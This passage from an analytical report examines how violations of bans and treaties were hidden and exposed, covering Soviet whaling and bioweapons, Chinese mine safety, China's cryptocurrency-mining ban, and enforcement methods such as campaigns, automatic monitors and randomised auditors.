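| --- | --- | --- |
| Years without a death | 0% | 4.6% |
| Years with a death | 16% | 15.8% |

Connections seem to protect a company only until someone dies. The evidence for the first row is thin because there were few reports of any kind. If connections made no difference, a result this uneven would still occur by chance about one time in nine.

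Fisman and Wang tested several innocent explanations for why connected companies report more deaths. More honest reporting is an unlikely reason, because accidents that killed at least three people, which are hard to hide, were also more than three times as common at these companies. Incompetent management is also unlikely, because the companies were more profitable than others. Nor does it seem that companies expecting deaths hired former mayors to deal with the consequences. If they had, their shares should have held up well after an accident, but in the next 30 trading days they fell by over 8 per cent relative to those of unconnected companies.

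The most persuasive test came from provinces that adopted "no safety, no promotion" rules, under which officials who missed their safety targets could not be promoted. Death rates then fell by 86 per cent at connected companies and 30 per cent at others. Bad management wouldn't explain this, because the rules changed officials' incentives without replacing the managers. However, the provinces chose whether to adopt the rules, so something else may have changed at the same time. Connected companies also received fewer pollution fines afterwards, and Fisman and Wang suspect that these companies had started using their influence to avoid environmental rules instead.

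This study is weaker evidence about coal than it looks, because only 25 of the companies were coal miners and the difference between connected and unconnected companies was smaller in coal than in almost any other industry. Fisman and Wang suggest that deaths are easier to hide at remote mines, which is plausible but would also make the coal data less reliable.

### Soviet whaling

In both studies of China, the central government had reason to want the truth, because its officials were exceeding the limits it set on deaths. The Soviet government had no such reason when it came to its whaling, since its own production plans required the violations.

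The Soviet Union was a founding member of the whaling convention of 1946, which took effect in 1948. Its governing body, the International Whaling Commission (IWC), limited how many whales fleets could kill, protected some species completely, and forbade killing undersized whales or nursing mothers. Each country reported its own catches. Ivashchenko and Clapham estimate in *Too Much Is Never Enough* that Soviet fleets killed 534,119 whales and did not report 178,726 of them, about a third.

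| Whales | Reported | Killed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humpback, Antarctic | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Southern right, Antarctic | 4 | 3,368 |
| Right, North Pacific | 11 | 681 |
| Sperm, North Pacific | 132,505 | 157,680 |
| Fin, Antarctic | 52,931 | 44,960 |

The Soviet Union reported about 8,000 more Antarctic fin whales than it killed. Ivashchenko and Clapham are unsure why, but the invented fin whales may have helped account for oil and meat from protected species. Because they offset unreported kills of other species, the difference between the total reported and the total killed understates how much of the record was false.

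False reports also led the IWC to encourage the hunting of female sperm whales when they were already severely depleted. Soviet whalers in the North Pacific were killing large numbers of undersized females and reporting them as males, so the IWC believed that males were under pressure from whaling. It lowered the minimum length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to encourage whalers to take more of the smaller females.

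Soviet planners in Moscow set catch targets without regard to how many whales were left. Crews that met the targets earned a bonus of 25 to 60 per cent of their salary, and planners often used one year's catch as the next year's target. Clapham and Ivashchenko's *A Whale of a Deception* describes a two-week sweep of the north-western Indian Ocean in which almost all of a Soviet fleet's kills were illegal.

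The fleets carried Soviet inspectors, and many of them did their job. Inspectors on the *Dalniy Vostok*, a factory ship in the North Pacific, wrote in 1966 that 73 per cent of its 6,006 whales had been caught in breach of the rules and that the fleet had still missed its target. In 1968 they banned the killing of undersized sperm whales, until Moscow told them by telegram to work with the captains towards the "unconditional fulfillment of the plan target". Later that year two telegrams arrived together, one condemning illegal catches and the other asking for 12,000 tonnes of raw products above the plan. The captains became so careful after the first that they caught nothing for three days, but by the autumn the fleet was freely killing undersized whales and nursing mothers again.

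All of these reports were secret. Foreign governments could see only indirect signs, such as the number of Soviet ships. Around 1960 the Soviet Union agreed to take 20 per cent of the Antarctic catch, which two fleets could easily have managed, and then increased its fleets there from two to four. Other countries may have assumed that Soviet whaling ran at a loss. Two historians later calculated, from the falsified catches, that Soviet whale oil cost 2.4 times as much to produce as to buy. The fleets actually took about 34 per cent of the Antarctic catch in 1962–63. Another sign was the closure of whaling stations in Australia and New Zealand, which ran out of whales. Two Soviet fleets had killed around 25,000 humpbacks between 1959 and 1961. Ivashchenko and Clapham think many people at the IWC knew that the Soviet Union was breaking the rules, though probably not on what scale.

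### What changed when foreign observers came aboard

In 1954 Norway proposed that foreign observers sail with the whaling fleets. The Soviet delegation repeatedly delayed the plan. It refused to discuss observers while other whaling countries were outside the convention, then wanted every country to ratify an agreement on quotas first, and then wanted to renegotiate the quotas. At one point it would accept observers only from communist countries. Japan often helped to delay the scheme, which did not start until 1972.

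A secret Soviet report from 1961 explains this reluctance. It estimated that Soviet fleets broke the rules in killing 60 per cent of the whales they took in the Antarctic, and predicted that humpbacks would disappear from the catch if observers were aboard.

Large-scale illegal whaling stopped in 1972, but *Soviet illegal whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2011) notes that some illegal catches continued despite the observers. Soviet whalers killed at least 17 blue whales in the first year of the observer scheme, according to Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought*. When a catcher boat had a forbidden whale, its crew radioed the factory ship so that someone could distract the observer for the time it took to cut up the whale, about half an hour.

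The observers probably caused much of the fall in catches, because one person can miss a few whales but not thousands. But whales had also become much scarcer by 1972, so catches would have fallen somewhat anyway.

The observers could not correct the old figures. Most of the false data could later be replaced because some Soviet biologists had kept the secret records, according to *Illegal Soviet Whaling* (2016). In 1993 Alexey Yablokov, a biologist who advised President Yeltsin, admitted the whole campaign to 1,500 scientists, according to the foreword to Berzin's memoir, *The Truth About Soviet Whaling*. Soviet whaling had ended six years earlier, and the Soviet Union had since dissolved.

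### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention and ratified it in 1975, when it was already expanding its own biological weapons programme.

Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that the government set up in 1973 and 1974. It passed for a civilian organisation that made vaccines and other medicines, and it did make some. This was good cover, because a tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax, and a laboratory that studies plague can plausibly say it is looking for a treatment. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, estimated that Biopreparat employed more than 30,000 people and the whole programme, including the military laboratories, about 60,000. He also described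 a factory in Kazakhstan that could have produced about 300 tonnes of anthrax within a year of an order to mobilise. These figures rely heavily on his memory, but other insiders and later foreign visitors confirmed that the programme was very large.

The convention had no inspectors. A country that suspected another could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Western governments had accepted these terms in 1972, partly because they thought inspections impractical and the weapons of little military use.

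In April 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The government blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak from a local military laboratory, and in 1984 the United States publicly accused the Soviet Union of violating the Biological Weapons Convention. Many scientists were unconvinced. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who studied the case, found the Soviet explanation plausible. The American government had also damaged its credibility by accusing the Soviet Union in 1981 of supplying a toxin weapon called "yellow rain" for use in South East Asia. Scientists who examined samples found mostly bee droppings.

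The decisive evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad. He defected to Britain in October 1989 and told intelligence officers that the organisation was developing biological weapons. The British and American governments pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in private. In January 1991 their experts visited four of the sites and saw equipment that had little plausible medical use, but their hosts denied any weapons work. Alibek, who had helped to organise the deception, moved to the United States in 1992 and gave an insider's account of the programme.

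Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992 and said that military work had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Meselson's team could then visit the city. They worked out where the victims had been during the day in early April 1979, and found that most had been in a narrow strip running downwind from the military laboratory. Animals had died of anthrax in villages further along the same line. Contaminated meat would not have caused deaths along the path of the wind. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had also kept tissue samples hidden from the KGB, the Soviet security service, and these showed that the victims had breathed the anthrax in.

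Russia agreed in 1992 to let American and British experts visit its biological sites, but its main military laboratories stayed closed to them. Outsiders therefore cannot confirm that all of the work stopped. Negotiations to add inspections to the convention collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

### How each violation came to light

| Case | Early sign | What settled it | Time until exposure |
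| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nandan mine flood | 81 men did not come home | A criminal investigation | Weeks |
| State coal mines under provincial control | Rising death rates | Nothing against any particular official | 13 years until Jia and Nie's first paper |
| Soviet whaling | More fleets than the quota needed, and vanishing humpbacks | Secret records and an official admission | 45 years |
| Soviet biological weapons | The Sverdlovsk outbreak | Defectors and an official admission | 17 years after ratification |

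In the Soviet cases, outsiders had good reasons for suspicion long before they had proof. Physical traces showed that something was wrong, but a reasonable person could attribute each one to an innocent cause, such as bad meat or an inefficient economy. People who had worked inside the programmes supplied the missing evidence. The full admissions came only after the Soviet state collapsed, so a more durable government might have kept both secrets for much longer.

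A large secret can last for years, although people often argue that somebody would talk. Suppose only 1,000 of Biopreparat's employees knew enough to prove what it was doing. Between 1974 and Pasechnik's defection in 1989, they had about 15,000 person-years in which to defect, and only one person of his importance did. Those who considered it faced prison or worse, and their families could seldom leave with them. Insiders are more likely to talk in a country where they can resign and speak to a newspaper, but a treaty also has to work in countries where they can't. This is one reason proposals to limit AI training rely so heavily on inspections.

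### Not knowing, and not wishing to know

The Soviet government knew about its whaling in detail. More often, a government says it knew nothing, and an investigator has to decide whether to believe it. American law has a useful test for individuals who claim ignorance. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court held that someone is wilfully blind, and not just careless, if he believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning of it.

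To show that a government believed it had a problem, an investigator needs warnings that reached someone with the power to act, such as an inspector's report or a letter from another country. The deliberate steps might include closing a monitoring station, transferring an inspector who finds too much, or forbidding staff to write things down. Never having had a monitoring station is weaker evidence, because many governments have never thought of building one or cannot afford to.

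Giving the government specific information and seeing what it does also helps. China disputed the campaigners' report on CFC-11 in public, but its authorities then destroyed secret plants. This suggests that the government had not known enough, rather than that it was protecting the trade, although some local officials may have been protecting it. By contrast, when foreigners asked about Sverdlovsk, the Soviet government gave them a false story and kept them away from the evidence for 13 years.

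The other whaling countries are harder to judge. They had seen the extra Soviet fleets, and many of their delegates suspected cheating. But most of the countries asked for observers, even if they did not press hard for them. Japan comes closer to wilful blindness, since it helped to delay the observer scheme while its own whalers were falsifying sperm whale records on a smaller scale.

Refusing to admit inspectors is weak evidence of a violation when a treaty doesn't require inspections, because honest governments also have military and commercial secrets. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 100 governments are violating a treaty, and that 90 per cent of violators and half of honest governments would refuse an inspection. Then 18 violators and 40 honest governments would refuse, so only 31 per cent of those refusing would be violators. If the treaty required inspections and only 5 per cent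 of honest governments still refused, 18 violators and four honest governments would refuse, and 82 per cent of those refusing would be violators. The Biological Weapons Convention didn't require governments to accept inspectors, so many honest governments might also have kept foreigners out, as the Soviet Union did at Sverdlovsk in 1979.

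## A worked assessment: China's ban on cryptocurrency mining

Bitcoin, the largest cryptocurrency, is a digital currency that no bank or government runs. Its payments go into a public record in batches called blocks, and miners compete to add each new block. A miner's computer makes a guess and puts it through a fixed calculation together with the contents of the block. If the result, called a hash, is below a set value, the miner wins some new bitcoin. Otherwise the computer guesses again. Nobody knows a better method than guessing, so a miner who wants to win more often needs more machines and more electricity. The hashrate is the number of guesses per second, usually given in exahashes per second (EH/s). An exahash is a billion billion guesses.

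Bitcoin's software adjusts the difficulty of mining so that miners add a block about every ten minutes, however many machines they run. Miners as a group therefore earn no more bitcoin by using more power, but a miner who cuts back alone earns a smaller share.

A large mine is a hall full of computers with a heavy power supply, much like a site for training AI models. China has banned one use of such halls while encouraging others, so its inspectors have to tell the uses apart.

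### The orders of 2021

China began driving out its cryptocurrency exchanges in 2017, but many local governments kept attracting miners with cheap power and tax breaks. In May 2021 a committee of the State Council promised a crackdown on mining too. The next month Sichuan, a province with abundant hydropower, ordered 26 mines to close and told power companies to stop supplying any mine in the province, according to Hong Kong Free Press. Officials visited to check that owners had removed their machines. Inner Mongolia and Qinghai had already ordered all their mines to shut.

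In September, the state planning body, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), issued the national order with ten other authorities. According to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021), their reasons were that mining uses a lot of energy, produces high carbon emissions and contributes little to the economy. The NDRC prohibited new mines and forbade power companies to supply miners. It also made the ban on new mines a criterion for judging how well local governments save energy. Existing mines had to close in stages, but the NDRC set no final deadline when it later put mining on its list of obsolete industries, as Forkast noted.

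China's central bank, the People's Bank of China, was more worried about financial order. Its *Notice on Further Preventing and Resolving the Risks of Virtual Currency Trading*, also from September 2021, committed officials to tracking mining as well as trading.

The NDRC's order is a formal ban, although it isn't a statute and doesn't make mining a crime in itself. Miners risk closure, the loss of their machines and an electricity surcharge. They also can't sue a partner who breaks a mining contract, because Chinese courts now treat such contracts as void. The ban still stands, and in September 2026 the security ministry repeated that cryptocurrency businesses are illegal, according to ABC Color's *Pekín asegura que las criptomonedas no son anónimas* (2026).

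### Estimating how much mining is left

The world's total hashrate has an excellent independent trace. Every block shows how difficult the puzzle was, so anyone can calculate

hashrate = average number of guesses needed for a block / average time between blocks

If a block takes 6 × 10²³ guesses and 600 seconds, the network's total hash rate is 1,000 EH/s. But a block doesn't show where the miner who produced it was, so estimates of China's share depend on weaker evidence.

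Most miners join a pool, a group that shares its winnings so that members get a steadier income. Their machines connect to the pool's server, which records an internet address that normally indicates the country. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* explains that several pools sent the Centre totals by country, from which it estimated the worldwide distribution. The sample covered between 32 and 38 per cent of the hashrate, mostly from pools formerly headquartered in China.

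The Cambridge map stops in January 2022. For later years, Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) bases its estimates on pool data, sales of mining machines and the use of particular control software. Its publisher, Luxor, sells equipment and services to miners, which gives it unusual data but makes its figures hard for outsiders to check.

In the table, the figures up to January 2022 come from Cambridge, and the later ones come from Luxor. Some of the hashrates are calculated from the shares.

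| Date | China's share of world hashrate | China's hashrate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2021 | 46% | About 70 EH/s |
| July and August 2021 | Near zero | Near zero |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | 30 EH/s |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | About 40 EH/s |
| October 2025 | 14.1% | 145 EH/s |
| January 2026 | 11.7% | 125 EH/s |
| June 2026 | 12.2% | 115 EH/s |

The October 2025 figure comes from Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025). The newest figure is from Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026), which ranks China third, behind the United States and Russia.

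China's hashrate is now higher than before the ban, because mining chips have become much more efficient. If the average machine used 60 joules per trillion guesses in 2021 and uses 20 to 25 now, China's miners drew about 4.2 gigawatts before the ban and draw 2.3 to 2.9 gigawatts today. Since the NDRC wanted to save energy, power use is probably the fairest measure of the gap, and on these assumptions it has fallen by only 30 to 45 per cent.

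China's share of the world's mining has fallen much further, but the ban didn't cause all of the decline. Mellor (2021), in *Is China’s Bitcoin crackdown cutting mining’s emissions—or shifting them somewhere else?*, credited the crackdown with a drop from three-quarters to under half. The Cambridge figures available at the time ended in April 2021, a month before the State Council committee's announcement, so most of that drop must have had other causes, such as the growth of mining in the United States.

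### Two months at zero

Taken literally, the Cambridge figures mean that China eliminated mining in July 2021 and had more than a fifth of the world's hashrate again by September. A great many machines must have stopped, because the world total sank to 57 EH/s on 27 June and took until late December to get back to 194 EH/s, close to its level before the ban. Miners who only hid their location would not have lowered the total. Luck typically shifts the daily estimate by 8 per cent, because miners find only about 144 blocks a day, but it can't explain a fall this large.

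The return is harder to believe. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) doubts that anyone could have found or built enough hidden sites within a month. It suggests that many Chinese miners kept working through the summer behind a virtual private network (VPN) or a similar proxy service, which passes traffic through a computer elsewhere, so that the pool records that computer's address.

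Simple arithmetic supports them. Their figures imply that the world total rose by about 16 EH/s between August and September, while China's hashrate supposedly rose by 30. Either miners outside China switched off 14 EH/s while mines there were expanding, or at least 14 EH/s of Chinese mining was already running in August under foreign addresses. The American share also fell, from 35.4 per cent in August to 27.7 per cent in September, according to the South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year* (2022). Such a fall would be expected if some of the "American" miners had been in China.

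A distant proxy costs a miner money because it delays his signal, and a block that reaches the network too late may earn nothing. Miners therefore have a reason to use a nearby proxy unless they are afraid to. The Cambridge researchers suggest that by September they had grown confident enough to use proxies inside China again. If so, the jump in September happened more because miners were less afraid than because mining had increased.

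The map had other errors. In January 2022 it put 5 per cent of the world's hashrate in Germany and Ireland, where the researchers knew of no significant mines. Hidden addresses could make the estimate for China too low, while a sample largely of formerly Chinese pools could make it too high. It is hard to say which error was larger.

Sales of mining machines provide a useful check on the evidence from internet addresses, because a VPN can't hide where a machine is delivered. Canaan, a maker of these machines, earned about 3 per cent of its revenue in China in 2022 and about 30 per cent in 2024. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) cites people in the supply chain who described brokers sending large batches to mines in Xinjiang, a vast and thinly populated region in the north-west. These people are anonymous, and a buyer in China may send the machines abroad. But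 sales records and internet addresses are prone to different errors, and both suggest that there is a lot of mining in China.

### Why mining still pays, and who else gains

Electricity makes up most of a miner's running costs. In mid-2026, according to Philpot's update, a thousandth of an EH/s earned a little over $30 a day. A recent machine provides about a fifth of that hashrate and draws 3.5 kilowatts, so at a rate of $32 it would earn $6.40 a day and use 84 kilowatt-hours. It would therefore earn 7.6 cents, or about 0.53 yuan, per kilowatt-hour.

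| Price of electricity per kilowatt-hour | Left over from 0.53 yuan of income |
| --- | --- |
| 0.25 yuan, for surplus power | 0.28 yuan |
| 0.70 yuan, an ordinary commercial rate | A loss of 0.17 yuan |
| 0.55 yuan, for surplus power with the minimum national surcharge on mines | A loss of 0.02 yuan |

The price of surplus power here is only an example, but it shows why mining survives where electricity has few other buyers. Xinjiang has a lot of coal, wind and solar power but too few lines to carry all of it to eastern cities. In the rainy season, Sichuan's dams produce more power than the province can use. Sichuan's surcharge on miners is 2 yuan, far above the national minimum of 0.30. A surcharge would ruin many of these miners, but they pay it only if their supplier treats them as miners.

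Mining was more profitable in 2021. By one estimate in the South China Morning Post, miners who shut down lost about 170 yuan in profit per machine a day. An owner with 1,000 machines would have lost about 62 million yuan in a year, and so had a strong reason to move or hide them instead.

Local governments can gain too. A mine pays for electricity that a power plant might otherwise waste, and it can bring in tax and raise the county's industrial output. It can also rent space in the many data centres that local governments encouraged but could not fill. As with golf courses, a county has little reason to give up these gains unless its superiors check. The NDRC tried to change that by making new mines count against local governments, but an official loses marks only for mines that somebody finds, which leaves room for selective implementation.

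Large mines probably don't survive because officials are unable to close them. In June 2021, provincial officials shut down sites within weeks by going through the power companies, which are mostly state-owned. Smaller mines are harder to find. A man who arranges sites for miners told the South China Morning Post that miners in China use VPNs and spread their machines over several places so that no single electricity bill looks unusual.

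### The big-data company in Fuzhou

The best-documented case of a disguised mine dates from before the ban. In 2017 Xiao Yi, the Communist Party secretary of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, led a group of officials to Germany and helped arrange a $1.69 billion deal with a mining company for a "supercomputer computing service center", TechNode reported. The centre turned out to be a large cryptocurrency mine.

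Xiao presented the local firm that ran the mine as a model of the digital economy. According to Shen (2023), in *Crypto-mining Chinese official given life in prison*, state television later accused him of telling the firm to "put up a performance" when other officials visited. The firm's 160,000 machines used 10 per cent of the city's electricity between 2017 and 2020. Broersma, in *China Ex-Official Publicly Shamed Over Crypto Corruption*, reports that Xiao had city departments invent electricity statistics and move the firm's consumption into other categories. He also helped the firm raise 2.4 billion yuan in government financing.

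Checking the firm's electricity use against its stated purpose might not have exposed the mining, because real data centres use a lot of power too. An inspector would have done better to open the machines, since specialised mining chips can do only one kind of calculation. She could also have asked for customers' invoices or measured the internet traffic, which is tiny at a mine. Her superiors could have asked the power plants and the regional grid how much electricity they had delivered to the site, to avoid relying on the city's statistics.

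In August 2023 a court in Hangzhou sentenced Xiao to life in prison for bribery and abuse of power. He had taken more than 125 million yuan in bribes, according to Caixin's *Ex-Provincial Official Gets Life for Bribery and Aiding Crypto Mining* (2023). The court dealt with the bribes separately from his help for miners, and Broersma links them to building contracts and promotions, so the bribery conviction doesn't show that the mining firm bought his protection. In a televised apology, Xiao blamed his "distorted view of political achievements". A prisoner's apology is poor evidence of his motives, though an ambitious official might well want a famous technology company in his city.

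Xiao began supporting the miners in 2017, four years before the national ban, and lost his post in 2021. According to the court, his conduct already broke Chinese rules. But because of the timing, the case is evidence of how a city can hide a mine, not of how officials have responded to the 2021 orders.

Other public bodies may have been mining when the ban began. According to *China to tighten virtual currency mining regulation* (Ouyang, 2021), the NDRC announced in November 2021 that it would focus on industrial-scale mining and state-owned entities. It would have had little reason to single out state-owned entities unless it knew or suspected that some of them were mining.

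Some of the checks on data centres were weak. In 2022 Shanghai's economic authorities told operators to inspect their own sites and sign a pledge not to mine. Companies that broke the pledge faced higher electricity prices and a mark on their public credit records. An honest operator might find a tenant who was mining secretly, but an operator who was mining himself could sign the pledge anyway.

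### The Xinjiang inspections of December 2025

On 13 December 2025, Jack Kong, a former co-chair of Canaan who now runs a chip company, posted that miners in Xinjiang faced new scrutiny. Two days later he claimed that the network had lost about 100 EH/s and that at least 400,000 machines in China had gone offline. Several news outlets repeated this as evidence of a huge shutdown.

TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* used figures from individual pools to check the claim. Foundry and Luxor, two pools that mostly serve North America, had the steepest falls and together lost about 200 EH/s. A cold spell had led American miners to switch off and leave power for other users. Pools with Chinese origins lost about 100 EH/s in total, but they have members in many countries, including the United States.

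The recovery was more informative than the fall. By 17 December the major pools together were only about 20 EH/s below their earlier level. A day later most had fully or nearly recovered, but one, SpiderPool, was still down by about 20 EH/s. If SpiderPool had many members in Xinjiang, its remaining shortfall may be the best measure of the mines that inspectors closed for longer. Other miners there may have switched off for a few days and restarted once the inspectors had left, as one would expect in an enforcement campaign.

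Kong's two numbers imply about 250 trillion guesses per second for each machine, which is realistic for a recent model. Philpot's update for the first quarter of 2026 repeats the figure of 400,000 machines but reports a fall in China's hashrate from 145 to 125 EH/s. At the speed Kong's numbers imply, a loss of 20 EH/s would mean 80,000 machines. Both of Philpot's figures could be true only if the average machine ran at a fifth of that speed.

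Bitcoin figures also don't capture the whole effect. The hashrate of Litecoin, another cryptocurrency, dropped by about 20 per cent at the same time and had not meaningfully recovered when TheEnergyMag published its analysis. Some of the miners that inspectors stopped in Xinjiang may have been mining Litecoin instead of Bitcoin.

China's bitcoin hashrate fell by another 10 EH/s, or 8 per cent, in the first half of 2026. Philpot's latest update links the decline to continuing enforcement in Xinjiang, but low prices are enough to explain it. Over the same months, the world total fell by about 12 per cent and the American hashrate by 14 per cent.

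### How well the ban has worked

The ban had a substantial effect, although people often cite it as a failure. It closed most of the large mines that had operated openly, and it has kept China's share of world mining far below its old level. If China had kept its 46 per cent share, it would have had about 430 EH/s in June 2026 instead of 115. That comparison overstates the ban's effect, because China's share was already falling before the ban. But even if the share would have dropped to 30 per cent without a ban, China would have had about 280 EH/s, and the ban would have removed nearly 60 per cent of that.

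The ban did much less to reduce mining worldwide than in China. Many of the machines moved abroad, and the global hashrate reached a new record in February 2022, eight months after its low point. By August 2021 the United States had 35 per cent of the hashrate and Kazakhstan 18 per cent, though hidden Chinese miners may have inflated both figures. Kazakhstan soon had power cuts and began to restrict miners itself. China saved energy, but the Cambridge researchers cite work suggesting that the ban worsened bitcoin's environmental footprint. Miners had left Sichuan's hydropower, and much of Kazakhstan's electricity came from coal.

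Mining probably survives mostly because local officials tolerate it as long as miners stay out of sight. TheEnergyMag's analysis of the inspections suggests that the authorities tolerated mines in remote parts of Xinjiang until some operators boasted about them on social media. This claim comes from the trade press, not officials, but the amount of power involved makes it plausible. If China's miners use 2.3 gigawatts, they would need 23,000 secret sites using 100 kilowatts each, enough for about 30 machines, or 115 sites using 20 megawatts each. Brokers sent large batches of machines to Xinjiang, which suggests that at least some sites are the larger kind. An electricity supplier can't overlook a 20-megawatt customer, so local officials could find out about one by asking the supplier.

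The small mines that split their machines between sites are better described as hidden than tolerated, and some local offices may be unable to find them. It is less clear whether Beijing tolerates the rest. It has punished Xiao and sent inspectors, but it has had more than four years of published estimates showing that mining continues. Records of which large mines the power companies reported, and what county officials then did, would help settle the question.

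## Judging what would make a ban hold

To make people obey a ban they now ignore, a government has to reduce what violators stand to gain, increase what they stand to lose, or make officials better off enforcing the ban. Governments have tried enforcement campaigns, automatic monitors, independent inspectors and targets for officials. Researchers have studied all four, mostly as ways to reduce pollution and workplace deaths in China and India, but only the study of inspectors was a randomised experiment.

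### Enforcement campaigns

In February 2015 China's environment ministry summoned the mayor of Linyi, a city in Shandong, after inspectors had found major violations at 13 of the city's 15 largest companies. Five days later the city ordered 57 of its largest factories to stop production. It cut power to a whole industrial park at midnight, while some factories were in the middle of production, and it closed firms that regulators had verified as compliant. In the following weeks it told 412 more factories to cut their output. In *Clean Air at What Cost?*, the political scientist Denise van der Kamp calls this approach "blunt force" regulation.

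The level of fine particles in Linyi's air fell 25 per cent between January and May. If that figure compares the two months, some of the drop was probably seasonal, because the air in northern China is usually dirtiest in winter. A senior local official later estimated that the measures had eliminated 60,000 jobs and caused businesses to default on 100 billion yuan of loans. After several months, a looming debt crisis forced the city to lift the closures.

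Measures like Linyi's were common. Between 2010 and 2015, local governments in 269 of China's 287 prefecture-level cities made thousands of factories in 11 polluting industries stop or reduce production. Using satellite data, van der Kamp found that these measures reduced pollution more than conventional enforcement did. But cities did not choose at random when to close factories, and some probably acted after a spell of unusually bad air, which might have improved anyway.

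Van der Kamp thinks campaigns make up for the central government's lack of control over local officials. She doubts the common explanation, a lack of inspectors, because the number of environmental staff in China rose steadily from 2005 to 2016. A minister in Beijing can't easily tell whether a city is measuring emissions properly at hundreds of factories, but he can find out whether the factories are running. Closing all of them therefore makes it obvious which officials have disobeyed. *Blunt Force Regulation and Bureaucratic Control* (van der Kamp 2023) argues in a later chapter that the closures served to scare officials into following central orders, rather than polluters into respecting the limits.

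If she is right, the effect should fade when Beijing stops watching, and it does seem to. Months after central inspectors had uncovered violations, provincial officials were again protecting those responsible, and pollution was back at its earlier level. This happens because the local office bears the losses from enforcement. In one northern county, a township lost 90 per cent of its tax revenue and more than half its jobs in a campaign against cement makers, which gave its officials a strong reason to let the industry return. Caixin Global's *China's Sweeping Pollution Crackdown Puts Chill on Economy* (2017) describes a factory owner who planned to wait and see whether he could reopen once the inspectors had left.

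Longer-lasting pressure from above has not worked much better. In *Centralizing Trends and Pollution Law Enforcement in China*, Van Rooij, Zhu and colleagues found that enforcement became stricter and more frequent as the central government took more control of it, but with only minor effects on pollution. Their study covers a gradual change in who directs enforcement, so it isn't a direct test of campaigns.

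A campaign can also weaken the ban by punishing people who obey it. Becker's condition assumes that only violators risk a penalty. When that isn't true, breaking the ban pays if

gain > (chance of punishment for violators − chance for those who obey) × penalty

Suppose a yearly campaign in the invented town closes half of the workshops that burn coal, and closure costs an owner $300,000. Burning coal then brings an expected loss of $150,000, more than the $100,000 it saves. But if the campaign also closes 40 per cent of the workshops that burn gas, an owner who switches to gas lowers his risk of closure by only ten percentage points. Switching saves him an expected $30,000 and costs him $100,000, so he keeps burning coal.

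Chinese business owners seem to have reasoned this way. Small-business owners told Caixin Global that inspectors were closing firms over matters unrelated to pollution, such as an expired business licence. Officials in a southern county destroyed a 40-year-old recycling industry and later urged the few remaining factories to move to a cleaner industrial park. One owner asked van der Kamp why he should pay higher rent there when he could not trust the government to treat him as clean afterwards.

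The editors' foreword to Feng's *Reflections on China's Campaign-Style Environmental Governance and the Way Forward* (2020) defends campaigns as a way to compensate when regular policies fail, especially when a task such as cutting pollution conflicts with growth targets. Campaigns are probably most useful when they achieve something that is expensive to undo. A secret CFC-11 plant that officials have demolished, for example, can't restart the day after the inspectors leave, as one that was only switched off could. After its campaign against CFC-11, China also kept inspectors at the plants that produced the chemical's main ingredient.

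### Automatic monitoring

Beijing would need fewer campaigns if it could trust the air-quality readings that cities send it. As part of its "war on pollution", China introduced automatic air monitors to counter suspected tampering by local officials. Cities switched to the monitors on different days, and *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) uses those differences in timing to estimate how much too low the earlier readings were.

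The study used a regression discontinuity design, which fits one trend to the readings before a certain date and another to the readings after it, then measures the gap between the two trends at that date. Automating a city's monitors would not suddenly make its air dirtier. The weather in one city might have changed on the day of the switch, but the same coincidence would not recur across the study's 654 separate comparisons. A consistent jump must therefore come mainly from how cities measured or reported their pollution.

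Reported PM10 levels rose by 35 per cent immediately and stayed higher. The average increase was 28.2 micrograms per cubic metre, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. Estimates showed a rise in more than 70 per cent of the cities, though the rise was statistically significant on its own in only 33 of these. Greenstone and colleagues also found that poorer and more polluted cities had under-reported more. That fits deliberate tampering, but poorer cities may also have had worse equipment, which could explain some of the rise.

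This distortion is much larger than the 8.5 altered days per city each year that Ghanem, Shen and Zhang found, probably because automation also reveals cities that had been lowering all their readings.

The new monitors gave the government and the public a truer measure of how dirty the air was, but the jump in readings doesn't show that the air became any cleaner. Automation did affect how people protected themselves. Online searches for face masks and air filters increased afterward, and such searches predict purchases well, so the earlier false readings had probably left many people breathing air they would have tried to filter.

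Automated monitoring also leaves some ways to cheat. Officials in Xi'an, for example, stuffed cotton yarn into air monitors. And people still have to punish the violations that monitors detect. If a mayor wants to protect a factory, an accurate reading helps only if it also reaches someone who doesn't share that interest.

### Inspectors whom the factory doesn't pay

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the people who checked their pollution. A court had set up the system in 1996 because it thought government inspections had failed. Plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year and sent a report to the state regulator. The rules looked strict, because the regulator could disqualify an auditor for false reports and no audit firm could check the same plant for more than three years in a row.

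The plants shopped around for auditors. They paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for a year's audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the samples. The regulator considered the reports unreliable and gave them little more than a formal review.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and chose 233 of them at random to follow new rules for two years, while the other 240 kept the old ones. Under the new rules:

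- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
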